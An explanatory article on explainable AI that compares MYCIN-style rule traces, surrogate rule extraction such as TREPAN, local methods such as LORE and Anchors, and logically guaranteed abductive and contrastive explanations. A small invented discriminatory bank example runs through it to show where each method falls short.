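# Rule-based explanations versus statistical and black-box interpretations of AI systems

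## What counts as an explanation of an AI decision?

Explainable AI is research that tries to give people reasons for the outputs of AI systems, such as those that sort loan applications, flag patients for closer examination or estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. People who use these outputs or are affected by them may want to know why a particular case came out as it did. Work on this problem began before the field had its current name. In the 1970s, a program called MYCIN helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs using if-then rules that its makers had written by hand, and a doctor could ask which rules had led to its advice. In machine learning, an algorithm fits the system to past cases, so nobody writes down rules for a user to consult. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) draws a parallel with the philosophy of science, where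 accounts of explanation also began with logical deduction and moved towards statistics.

### Models, features and black boxes

A model is a function that takes inputs called features, which describe a case, and returns an output. Features might include a person's income or age. The output is called a prediction even when it does not concern the future, such as when a model labels a scan "tumour". A decision is what somebody then does with the prediction. For example, a bank might refuse every applicant whose predicted risk of default exceeds ten per cent. When software applies the threshold automatically, writers often use "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably, which does little harm.

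A black box is a model whose workings are either hidden or too complex for a person to follow. If a company keeps a simple scoring formula secret, disclosing it would solve the problem. But publishing every parameter of a large neural network would barely help a reader understand how it works.

An explanation can be local, accounting for one decision, or global, accounting for the behaviour of the whole model. A person can read the reasons for a decision directly from a small decision tree, but a black box usually needs a separate method to produce an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) warns that a post-hoc rationalisation may fit the observed behaviour and still have little to do with how the model reached its decision. The paper also distinguishes explaining how a model used the features from explaining how the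 model came to be that way, through its training data and background knowledge. Most research covers only the use of features, but an engineer who wants to repair a model also needs that history.

### The Old Boys' Club Bank

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, invented a lender that is small enough to see whole. The Old Boys' Club Bank knows two things about each applicant, gender and credit, and it follows a fixed procedure:

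1. Run a credit check if the applicant is a man, and otherwise run none.
2. Record a failed check if a check took place and the credit was bad.
3. Grant the loan if the applicant is a man with no failed check on record.

Only four kinds of applicant are possible, so the bank's entire behaviour fits in a table.

| Applicant | Credit check | Failed check on record | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, good credit | yes | no | granted |
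| Man, bad credit | yes | yes | refused |
| Woman, good credit | no | no | refused |
| Woman, bad credit | no | no | refused |

Bob, a man with bad credit, applies for a loan and the bank refuses him. The refusal is easy to explain. He would have got the loan if he had good credit, but he would still have been refused if he were a woman, so the reason was his credit.

Alice is a woman with bad credit, and the bank refuses her too. Her gender seems to be the reason, since nobody at the bank looked at her credit, but the test that worked for Bob does not support this. Had Alice been a man, the bank would have checked her credit, found it bad and refused her. Had her credit been good, the bank would still have refused her because she is a woman. Since neither change alone gets her the loan, a strict reading of the test would leave her refusal without a reason. Changing both does get her the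 loan, so one could call her gender and credit jointly responsible, but that leaves open how much of the responsibility belongs to each.

### A rule, a statistic or a cause

People who ask why an AI system made a decision may want a rule that covers the case, a statistical summary of which factors mattered, or a cause. Philosophers of science studied all three long before anyone applied them to software, and the literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) divides the philosophical work in much the same way.

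Carl Hempel gave the classical account of explanation by rule, the covering-law model, which he published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. On this model, to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one general law that the deduction needs. The bank's policy provides such a deduction: the bank refuses every woman, Alice is a woman, so the bank refuses Alice. Unfortunately, it also provides another that is just as sound. The bank refuses everyone with bad credit, Alice has bad credit, so the bank refuses Alice.

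A valid deduction from a true rule can cite something that has no bearing on the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a man called John Jones who takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that Jones does not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Hempel guarded against one kind of empty generalisation by requiring a law rather than a coincidence. If every member of a school board in 1964 was bald, being on the board still does not explain why any of them was bald. This requirement matters for AI because software can easily find a rule that held for all of last year's applicants but fails for the next one.

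Hempel also allowed for laws that hold only with some probability. If most patients who take penicillin recover quickly from a streptococcal infection, his statistical model says that penicillin explains a patient's quick recovery by making it likely. Salmon dropped the demand for high probability and asked which facts change the probability. His explanation of a case consists of the overall rate of the outcome, a division of the population into groups within which no further fact changes the rate, the rate in each group, and the group the case belongs to.

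Suppose that men and women apply to the bank in equal numbers and that half of each have good credit. The bank then approves 25 per cent of all applicants. It approves 50 per cent of men and no women, and 50 per cent of those with good credit and none of those with bad, so the figures for gender and credit are the same. Salmon's division puts men with good credit in one group, with an approval rate of 100 per cent, and everybody else in another, with a rate of zero. Alice is in the second group, along with Bob and women with excellent credit. This description is statistically correct and complete, but it gives no reason to prefer gender to credit as an explanation. Many current methods, including SHAP, also give their results as numbers, with a score for each feature.

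More generally, statistics can't always distinguish between causal structures. The pattern of dependence can be the same whether one factor causes a second, which causes a third, or the second causes both of the others. James Woodward's account of causal explanation therefore starts from interventions, which are changes someone makes to one factor while ensuring that any effect runs through that factor alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) explains that, on this account, one factor causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. A good explanation then answers questions about what would have happened had things been different. Jones's pills are not an explanation by this standard, because taking them away changes nothing.

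Changing one factor at a time does not explain Alice's refusal. Gender is certainly a cause of the bank's decisions in general, since changing the gender of a woman with good credit would change the decision. Credit is also a cause in general, as Bob's case shows. But Alice wants to know which of them caused her own refusal, and changing either one alone would not reverse it. So even someone who is sure that explanations must be causal needs a more precise account of cause than this test provides.

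In *Position*, Karimi (2026) argues that the questions people ask of explainable AI, whether about the data, the model or a single decision, are really causal questions, and that a true causal model is both necessary and sufficient to answer them fully. The argument depends heavily on its definitions, since he counts an answer as accurate and complete only if it agrees with what the true causal model predicts. Woodward's approach is more modest and allows for non-causal explanations. Karimi also distinguishes causes in the world from causes inside the model, which are easy to confuse. An explanation that cites income may be right about what changed the model's output but wrong about what makes people default on loans.

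### Faithfulness, and two uses of "black box"

An explanation of a decision is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but misdescribes the model, and suggest that this may be the worst case.

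A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

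Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a black box's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes one of the simpler proxies, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This test is sensible, but in the bank example it scores two different explanations equally. An observer who is told that Alice was refused because of her gender will correctly expect the bank to refuse a woman with good credit, but will wrongly expect it to lend to a man with bad credit. If the observer is told that her credit was the reason, the prediction about the man will be right and the one about the woman will be wrong.

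Gender and credit tie because the table of outcomes treats them alike. They differ only in the order in which the bank checks them. A rival bank that checked everybody's credit first, and asked about gender only when the credit was good, would grant and refuse exactly the same loans, but it would turn Alice away at the credit check. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume, usually without stating it, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The two banks are a counterexample to this assumption.

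The phrase "black box" can describe either a model or a method of explanation. A black-box method feeds inputs to a model and records the outputs, without using anything in between. It works on any model, including one that is fully open to inspection. It must give the same explanation for both banks, however carefully it is designed.

A rule-based explanation may well come from a method of this kind. One common approach is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box. The surrogate can be a decision tree or a list of rules, and its fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the original. For example, if the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the rule "approve good credit, refuse bad credit" agrees with the Old Boys' Club Bank three times out of four, and it gives the correct result for Alice. The rule is short and readable, and it does not mention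 gender. Mattioli and colleagues observe that the most popular explanation methods, which rely on surrogates, often lack rigorous guarantees, unlike methods that derive an explanation from the model by logic. A reader who receives a rule should therefore ask whether it holds for every possible input or only imitates the model most of the time.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that when a model is called "inherently interpretable", the claim still needs checking. They cite attention mechanisms, parts of a neural network that weight the words of a text. Researchers treated those weights as a direct view of the model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on that view. Jacovi and Goldberg also think no explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a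 given purpose.

### Trust and accountability

Making users trust a system is a poor aim, taken literally, because some systems do not deserve trust. Yet developers often give it as their reason for wanting explanations. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that people trust a system to do something in particular, called a contract, and that the system is trustworthy if it can keep to that contract. One could safely trust the Old Boys' Club Bank never to lend to a man with bad credit, but it would be a mistake to trust it to assess women on their merits.

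On their definition, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a loan officer relies on a program because the screen looks professional, that trust is unwarranted, even if the program is excellent. To test whether trust is warranted, researchers can measure how much people trust the system, secretly make it worse, and measure again. If trust doesn't change, something other than the system's trustworthiness caused it. In daily use, warranted trust means relying on the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and how confident people feel may not match how well they do this. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) therefore sets calibrated trust as the goal, which means avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust. An explanation that makes people rightly suspicious of a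 bad model is a success by this standard, although it would count as a failure in a survey of user confidence.

Accountability has different requirements. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to determine whether a decision met specific standards, so that somebody can be held responsible if it did not. This requires a standard and a named party who must give reasons that others can check, contest and act on. The loan officer needs to know when to overrule the program, but Alice, who cannot overrule it, needs something she can use against the bank or to change her own position. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) gives the example of an explanation that reveals that a model discriminates by age, which the person affected can use as an argument in legal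 proceedings.

Suppose the bank refuses all women and anyone with bad credit, and it writes to Alice that her credit is bad. The statement is true, she can verify it, and it seems to show her what to do. But if she spends two years repairing her credit and applies again, the bank will still refuse her because she is a woman. A letter stating that the bank does not lend to women would not help her qualify, but she could use it to bring a case against the bank. That letter would explain the refusal without justifying it, although in ordinary speech "explain" can mean either. Her own file could not supply the evidence for her case, because the bank would also have refused a man with her credit. She would need to see how it treated women with good credit.

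## How do rule-based explanations work?

A rule-based explanation is an if-then statement that presents a few facts about a case as enough to produce the decision, such as "if the applicant is a woman, refuse the loan". When a system already consists of rules, software can explain a decision by recording the rules used to reach it. A neural network has no rules to record, so someone has to construct rules that match its behaviour. The two kinds of rule look the same to a reader, although the system used only the recorded ones to make its decision.

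### Replaying the rules in MYCIN

MYCIN, the program that advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs in the 1970s, worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude something about identity and tried them one by one. If a rule depended on a fact that MYCIN lacked, finding that fact became a new goal, which it pursued through further rules or by asking the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how the program stored these steps in a "history tree", which linked each goal to the rule that had made it necessary. The tree also recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why.

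In one consultation, MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. MYCIN went one step up the tree and printed the rule it was trying to apply, Rule 037. MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, the rule would give "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty of 0.8 out of 1, that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor typed WHY again, and MYCIN printed Rule 003, which used the family to identify the organism.

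HOW went down the tree instead. When the doctor asked how MYCIN knew that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 027. When asked how it knew that the organism was gram-negative, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered. These answers were fairly easy to put into English because MYCIN's makers had written every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and given each function a translation template.

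The Old Boys' Club Bank could keep the same kind of record. Its last rule grants a loan if the applicant is male and has no failed check on file. Alice fails the first condition, so her trace reads "not male, so reject". Bob meets the first condition but fails the second, and asking HOW traces the failed check back to his bad credit. The trace therefore shows which condition led to Alice's rejection, which the table of outcomes did not. At the rival bank, which checks everybody's credit first, her trace would correctly show her credit as the reason.

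### What a trace leaves out

William Clancey discovered the limits of MYCIN's explanations when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. One of his examples in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN had no record of this, so it could show that it had applied the rule but not explain why the rule existed. A doctor needs to know the reason to judge whether a dangerous infection justifies an exception.

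Clancey also found that conditions which looked alike in a rule served different purposes. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition had no bearing on the diagnosis and was there only because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, but a trace would list both conditions as if they were medical evidence. The order of the questions could also mislead a student. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it sometimes considered a disease first only because someone had entered that rule first.

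*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a similar problem with a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. If a patient had high calcium, the program could report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. It could not explain that high calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can be fatal. The programmers had used this knowledge to write the program, but the program could run without it, just as a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. Swartout did see one advantage in traces. Because they are generated from the code, they always match it, while explanations that a programmer writes separately can stop matching it.

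His remedy was to record the reasoning behind the program as well. He built an automatic programmer that wrote the digitalis advisor from a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles of treatment, and recorded how it derived each step. When a doctor asked why the new version asked for the potassium level, it could explain that low potassium increases the same danger that digitalis does, so the dose might have to be reduced. Such an explanation is only as good as the facts and principles that people supply. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey looked back on justifications of this sort as after-the-fact accounts of a design. He concluded that they help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

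The criticism matters more to a doctor than to Alice. A doctor needs to know the reasons behind a rule to decide whether to follow the advice. Alice wants to know what the bank did, and a trace that reads "not male, so reject" is useful to her even though, or especially because, nobody can give a good reason for the rule.

### Copying a black box into rules

Machine-learned systems lacked the kind of rules that MYCIN had replayed, and researchers began looking for ways to reintroduce some. Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Each path through the tree, from the first question to an answer, is an if-then rule.

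TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training cases with the network's answers. It then finds the condition that best separates one answer from the other, divides the cases accordingly, and repeats this within each group. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data after a few divisions, because few cases reach the lower branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases that meet all the conditions on the path so far and using the network to label them, so it always has at least 1,000 cases from which to choose the next division. It works first on the branch where further division could most improve the tree's match with the network. To find that branch, it multiplies the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those for which the tree's answer differs from the network's. Craven and Shavlik stopped each tree at 15 divisions to keep it readable.

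They measured each tree's fidelity, its rate of agreement with the network, on cases that the algorithm had not used. On data about heart disease, the trees had a fidelity of 94.1 per cent. Their accuracy, the share of patients they diagnosed correctly, was 81.8 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for the networks and 71.0 per cent for trees that a standard program learned directly from the data. Fidelity in three other tests ranged from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent. These are good results for small trees, but a fidelity of 94.1 per cent still means that the tree and the network disagree about one patient in seventeen, and the tree cannot explain the network's diagnosis of that patient.

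Even a tree with perfect fidelity can apply its tests in a different order from the system it explains. Two small trees reproduce the Old Boys' Club Bank's decisions exactly, one using the bank's own order and the other using its rival's. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, TREPAN has no basis for choosing between the trees.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a program that uses a process modelled on evolution to find sets of rules that imitate a neural network. The program scores 100 candidate rule sets by how often each agrees with the network, recombines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this for 200 generations. When agreement was the only goal, the rule sets for heart disease averaged between 75 and 132 conditions, too many to be a useful explanation. When the program also favoured shorter rule sets, the averages fell to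 between 5 and 7 conditions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Kodavanti and colleagues also trained networks only on patients whose measurements fell in the middle of the range, then tested them on patients with extreme values. In one test on breast cancer, the networks classified 75.9 per cent of the extreme cases correctly, and the concise rule sets 92.5 per cent. The rules' higher accuracy is useful for diagnosis, but it counts against them as an explanation of the network. Two models that differ by more than 16 points in accuracy must disagree on at least 16 per cent of cases, so the rules often did not match the network's behaviour on unusual patients. A hospital in this position might do better to use the rules instead of the network. Models that learn short rule lists from the start are based on the same idea.

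Because the original training data may be secret or lost, Kodavanti and colleagues also tried generating random inputs for the network to label. The resulting rules were less accurate about real patients. The researchers suggest that the network is less reliable on inputs for which it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced its errors. Reproducing those errors is useful for anyone who wants to understand the network.

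Other recent work combines explanations of single decisions into general rules. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) does this for a model that classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. The local rules are logically guaranteed, but the combined rules are not, so the evidence for them is again their fidelity, the measured rate at which they agree with the model. On Cora, a standard collection of scientific papers, 77 rules reached a fidelity of 90.7 per cent, while an earlier method reached 78.6 per cent with 318 rules. Researchers have also begun to extract rules from language models that act as judges, as in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025).

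### Explaining one decision at a time

A black box that is far too complicated for a short set of rules to copy may still behave simply among cases that resemble Alice's. Local methods rely on this. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) proposed one called LORE. It generates artificial neighbours of the case, about half of which receive the same decision and half the opposite one, and fits a small decision tree to them. The path the case follows through the tree becomes the rule. LORE then looks for paths to the opposite decision that would require the fewest changes to the case.

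In the LORE paper's example, an unemployed 22-year-old without a car applies to borrow 10,000 and the model rejects the application. LORE explains the rejection with the rule that the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and wants more than 5,000. It also shows that the model would approve a loan of 5,000 or less for someone over 25, or a loan for a clerk with a car. On a German data set of credit applicants, the local trees scored 0.988 out of 1 for agreement with the black box on the artificial neighbours, but LORE had fitted the trees to those same neighbours. On the applicants whose decisions needed explaining, tree and black box agreed 92.5 per cent of the time, so about one applicant in thirteen received an explanation for a decision the black box had not made.

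### How Anchors finds a rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, build reliability into the definition of an explanation. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case being explained, that almost always leads to the same prediction however the other features vary. To make this definition precise, one must specify how often the prediction has to stay the same and how the other features are varied.

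Let x be the case to be explained, f the model and A a candidate rule. The method needs a way of producing altered versions of x, known as perturbed inputs. For a table of applicants, it can keep the features that A mentions and take the rest from another applicant's record. Write z for a perturbed input. The precision of the rule is the probability that the model treats z like x, given that z meets the rule's conditions:

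precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that A holds for z )

Its coverage is the probability that a perturbed input meets the conditions in the first place, when the method draws inputs without holding any of them fixed:

coverage(A) = P( A holds for z )

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least τ, which they set at 0.95. Nobody can compute the precision of a rule exactly for an arbitrary black box, so the method estimates it from samples and asks only for high confidence in the result:

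P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ at 0.05, there should be at least 95 per cent confidence that the rule is at least 95 per cent precise. If several rules pass, the method selects the one with the largest coverage, because a rule that applies to more cases explains more of the model's behaviour.

The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to everybody, and adds one condition at a time. At each step, the program lists every condition it could add, generates perturbed inputs that satisfy each extended rule, and sends them to the model. To avoid wasting samples, it concentrates them on the candidate that looks best and the one most likely to prove better, until it can tell the two apart to within a set tolerance. If it is unclear whether a promising rule meets the 0.95 threshold, the program draws more samples until it is confident either way.

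The full version of Anchors carries ten candidate rules forward at each step, because a search that kept only the best one could never undo a bad early choice. It also tracks the valid rule with the largest coverage so far and discards any candidate whose coverage is no larger, since adding a condition can never make a rule apply to more cases. The search can still be slow, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds it up by reusing and transforming rules it has already found.

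Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would turn out badly. For one loan, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to predict a bad loan. For another, the anchor predicted a good loan if the score was between 649 and 699 and the amount was between 5,400 and 10,000 dollars. Across three data sets and three types of model, anchors had an average precision between 93.4 and 99.7 per cent on new cases, and people in a small user study applied them quickly. Coverage, the share of cases to which an anchor applies, was much lower. It averaged 28.6 per cent at best, and only 1.1 per cent for a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again.

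Cases near the boundary between two decisions are the hardest to anchor. One model gave a man a 57 per cent chance of earning more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the anchor for this prediction needed nine of his twelve features, including his country, race and occupation, so it did little more than describe him. Anchors can also contradict each other, since those that explain different decisions about two people may both apply to a third. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely and suggested raising the threshold if it happens.

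### Two anchors for Alice

Suppose again that the four kinds of applicant are equally common, so gender and credit are independent and each has two equally likely values. Four rules could explain why the bank refused Alice.

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 1/2 |
| bad credit | 1 | 1/2 |
| woman and bad credit | 1 | 1/4 |

The empty rule fails because the bank refuses only three applicants out of four, so the program tries adding a condition. When it keeps "woman" and picks credit at random with even odds, the bank refuses every generated applicant. The same happens when it keeps "bad credit" and picks gender at random with even odds. Both rules pass the threshold with the largest coverage available. The combined rule applies to half as many people, so the program drops it. The definition gives no way to choose between the other two, so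 the reason Alice receives may depend on which feature the program happens to examine first.

A different set of applicants would break the tie, but the result would be no better. If only 30 per cent of applicants are women and half have bad credit, "bad credit" covers more people and becomes the anchor. If 70 per cent are women, "woman" becomes the anchor, even though the bank follows the same procedure. A bank that attracts few women, perhaps because of its reputation, would therefore tend to produce explanations that omit its discrimination.

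The precision threshold can also admit misleading rules. If the bank lends only to men with good credit, and they make up 4 per cent of applicants, the rule "refuse everybody" has a precision of 0.96. It meets the definition of an anchor even though it is wrong about everyone the bank lends to. Logically guaranteed rules allow no such exceptions.

Giving Alice both rules would be better because she would learn that either fact was enough for a refusal. In *ProToMEx*, Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026) similarly argue for separating the reasons behind a decision. A lender might refuse someone for low income combined with high debt, or for an unstable work history, and a single ranking of features does not separate these two reasons. Their method looks for recurring combinations of feature values and can report several for one decision.

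But even a complete list of anchors would not show which rule the bank had followed. Ribeiro and colleagues describe anchors as faithful by construction, which is true, to within the threshold, if faithfulness means matching the model's outputs on the perturbed inputs. Anchors would find the same two rules for the rival bank. "Bad credit" accurately describes how the Old Boys' Club Bank behaves, even though the bank never looked at Alice's credit. To establish that, an auditor would need the bank's record of the steps it took.

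## What does a logical explanation guarantee?

A logical explanation picks out some of the facts in a case and guarantees that the model gives the same decision for every possible input that shares them. Software proves that this holds, whereas Anchors relies on sampling. An anchor can fail for one input in twenty and still count as an explanation.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

As before, let x be the case to be explained and f the model. Let z be any input that the features allow, however unlikely. A set S of features is sufficient for the decision if fixing those features at their values in x settles it:

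for every z: if z agrees with x on S, then f(z) = f(x)

An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set of features, meaning that if any one were left out, some input that matched the rest would receive a different decision. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro et al., 2026) gives the example of a neural network that diagnoses flu in a 40-year-old who weighs 70 kilograms, sneezes and has a headache. If the network would diagnose flu in anyone with both symptoms, whatever their age and weight, and neither symptom is enough alone, the two symptoms together are an abductive explanation.

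A contrastive explanation concerns the opposite outcome. A set C of features can change the decision if

for some z: z agrees with x on every feature outside C, and f(z) ≠ f(x)

A set of features is a contrastive explanation if changing those features can change the decision and changing only some of them cannot. It identifies the features that would have to change, while a counterfactual explanation also gives new values for them.

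The Old Boys' Club Bank uses only two features, so one can work out all its explanations by hand.

| Applicant | Loan | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, good credit | granted | gender and credit together | gender; credit |
| Man, bad credit (Bob) | refused | credit | credit |
| Woman, good credit | refused | gender | gender |
| Woman, bad credit (Alice) | refused | gender; credit | gender and credit together |

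*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Bob's gender appears in none of his explanations, so it is irrelevant to the decision about him. Gender and credit are both relevant to Alice's refusal.

The last two columns of the table determine each other. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if removing any member would break this condition. Each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The man with good credit has two contrastive explanations, gender and credit, so his only abductive explanation contains both features. Alice has one contrastive explanation, which contains both features, so each feature alone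 is an abductive explanation.

This holds in general. If an abductive explanation shared no features with some contrastive explanation, one could change the decision without changing any feature in the abductive explanation, so it would not be sufficient. Conversely, if a set of features is not sufficient, some input matches the case on all of them but gets a different decision. The features on which that input differs must include a contrastive explanation, which shares no features with the set. Létoffé and colleagues trace the idea to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

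### One feature at a time

The standard algorithm for finding an abductive explanation is short:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the case.
2. Free one feature that has not had its turn.
3. Ask a solver whether any input that agrees with the features still fixed gets a different decision.
4. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
5. Repeat until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form the explanation.

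A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that there are none. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) shows how to write the constraints for boosted trees, a type of model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each path through a tree becomes an implication, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, this tree contributes 1". The constraints also include the values of the fixed features and the requirement that the total give a different decision from the original one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, those values are a counterexample, and the freed feature must be fixed again.

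The algorithm needs only one pass over the features, with one solver call for each. Freeing more features can only admit more inputs, so a feature that was necessary early in the loop is still necessary at the end. No feature can be removed from the resulting explanation, though a shorter one with different features may exist. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that finding the shortest explanation is a harder optimisation problem.

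Suppose the program explains Alice's loan refusal and frees gender first. With "bad credit" still fixed, the solver searches for an applicant who gets a loan and finds none, so gender stays free. The program then frees credit as well, and the solver searches for any applicant who gets a loan. It finds a man with good credit, so the program fixes credit again and returns "bad credit" as the explanation.

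If the program frees credit first, it searches for a woman who gets a loan. There is none, so credit stays free. Freeing gender as well would also allow a man with good credit, who does get a loan, so the program keeps gender fixed and returns "woman" as the explanation.

Both answers are correct, and neither contains a superfluous condition. Which one Alice receives depends on the order of the loop. A program that went through the features alphabetically would reach credit before gender and return "woman", while one that followed a form asking for gender first would return "bad credit". A bank could therefore hide its discrimination by choosing the order that returns "bad credit", and the explanation it sent Alice would still be mathematically proven. It could not do this to a woman with good credit, because her only abductive explanation is her gender.

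The order matters for ordinary models too. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAME* that the order strongly affects the length of an explanation and the time needed to find it. Choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

Either of Alice's features can be freed while the other stays fixed, but freeing both would leave an empty explanation, which would wrongly imply that the bank refuses everybody. Boumazouza and colleagues prove that, in general, features that are individually irrelevant can be critical together, so a program cannot test them all in parallel and discard every one that passes.

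### What the proof covers

Unlike Anchors, the solver works from a full description of the model, which makes the proof possible. But the explanation doesn't describe how the model works. An abductive explanation is defined only in terms of inputs and decisions, so Alice would get the same two reasons from the rival bank, as she would with anchors.

Even for a very simple system, a logical explanation can differ from what a trace suggests. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, study automata, which read a word letter by letter and accept or reject it. One of their examples accepts the word "bbbbb". The "b" in third place is enough on its own to explain this, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word that has one there. A trace instead makes the first two letters look like the reason, because it shows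 the automaton reaching an accepting state after reading them.

The guarantee also covers only the model's decision, not its confidence. In an example from Chagas and colleagues, a model classified one person in a census data set with 98 per cent confidence. An abductive explanation with five features guaranteed the same class for everyone who shared those feature values, but the model's confidence could be as low as 51 per cent for some of them. An explanation with six features, chosen to keep confidence high, guaranteed confidence of at least 89 per cent. A stronger guarantee did not always require a longer explanation. In one of the two classes of a spam data set, a different explanation of the same length guaranteed higher confidence for 34 per cent of the cases.

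### Which models are fast and which are slow

Finding an abductive explanation for a single decision tree is easy. A program can test whether a set of features is sufficient by checking whether any path to a different decision is compatible with them. The explanation can be shorter than the path the case followed. For example, in a tree that follows the Old Boys' Club Bank's own order, Bob follows the path "man, bad credit", but the only abductive explanation for his decision is "bad credit". *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes earlier work that removes redundant conditions from tree paths in this way. Fast algorithms also exist for linear classifiers and several other families of models.

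Finding logical explanations for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks is computationally hard. No known method is fast in every case, and in the worst cases the running time may grow very quickly with the size of the model. Each tree in a forest is simple, but a solver may have to consider a huge number of combinations of paths through the trees.

Explaining boosted trees is nevertheless manageable in practice. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, explained 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets with between 7 and 60 features. The models had 50 trees per class, each at most three or four levels deep. Finding an abductive explanation took 1.5 seconds on average, and half took less than 0.3 seconds. The explanations contained nine features on average.

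On the same data sets, small neural networks with 24 hidden neurons had longer abductive explanations, averaging almost 20 features. Ignatiev and colleagues did not time computing these explanations separately, but finding a contrastive explanation and then an abductive explanation for the changed input took 0.3 seconds on average.

Images take much longer to explain because they have so many features. Gomes and colleagues used 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits and a network of six layers with eight neurons each, which is tiny by current standards. The original method took 9,171 seconds to explain 20 images, or more than seven minutes each. Their improved method produced the same explanations in about two minutes each.

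The improvement comes from avoiding difficult solver calls. In one illustration, a network has two inputs, 0.7 and 0.2, and its first output, 1.4, is larger than its second, 0.4. To test whether the second input matters, the program lets it vary between 0.2 and 0.5 and calculates rough limits for each output. The first must lie between 1.1 and 1.7, and the second between 0.4 and 1.0. These ranges do not overlap, so the first output stays larger, the decision cannot change, and the program can free the input without calling the solver. When the program tests the first input, the ranges do overlap. This may only mean that the limits are too rough, so the program has to call the solver to find out.

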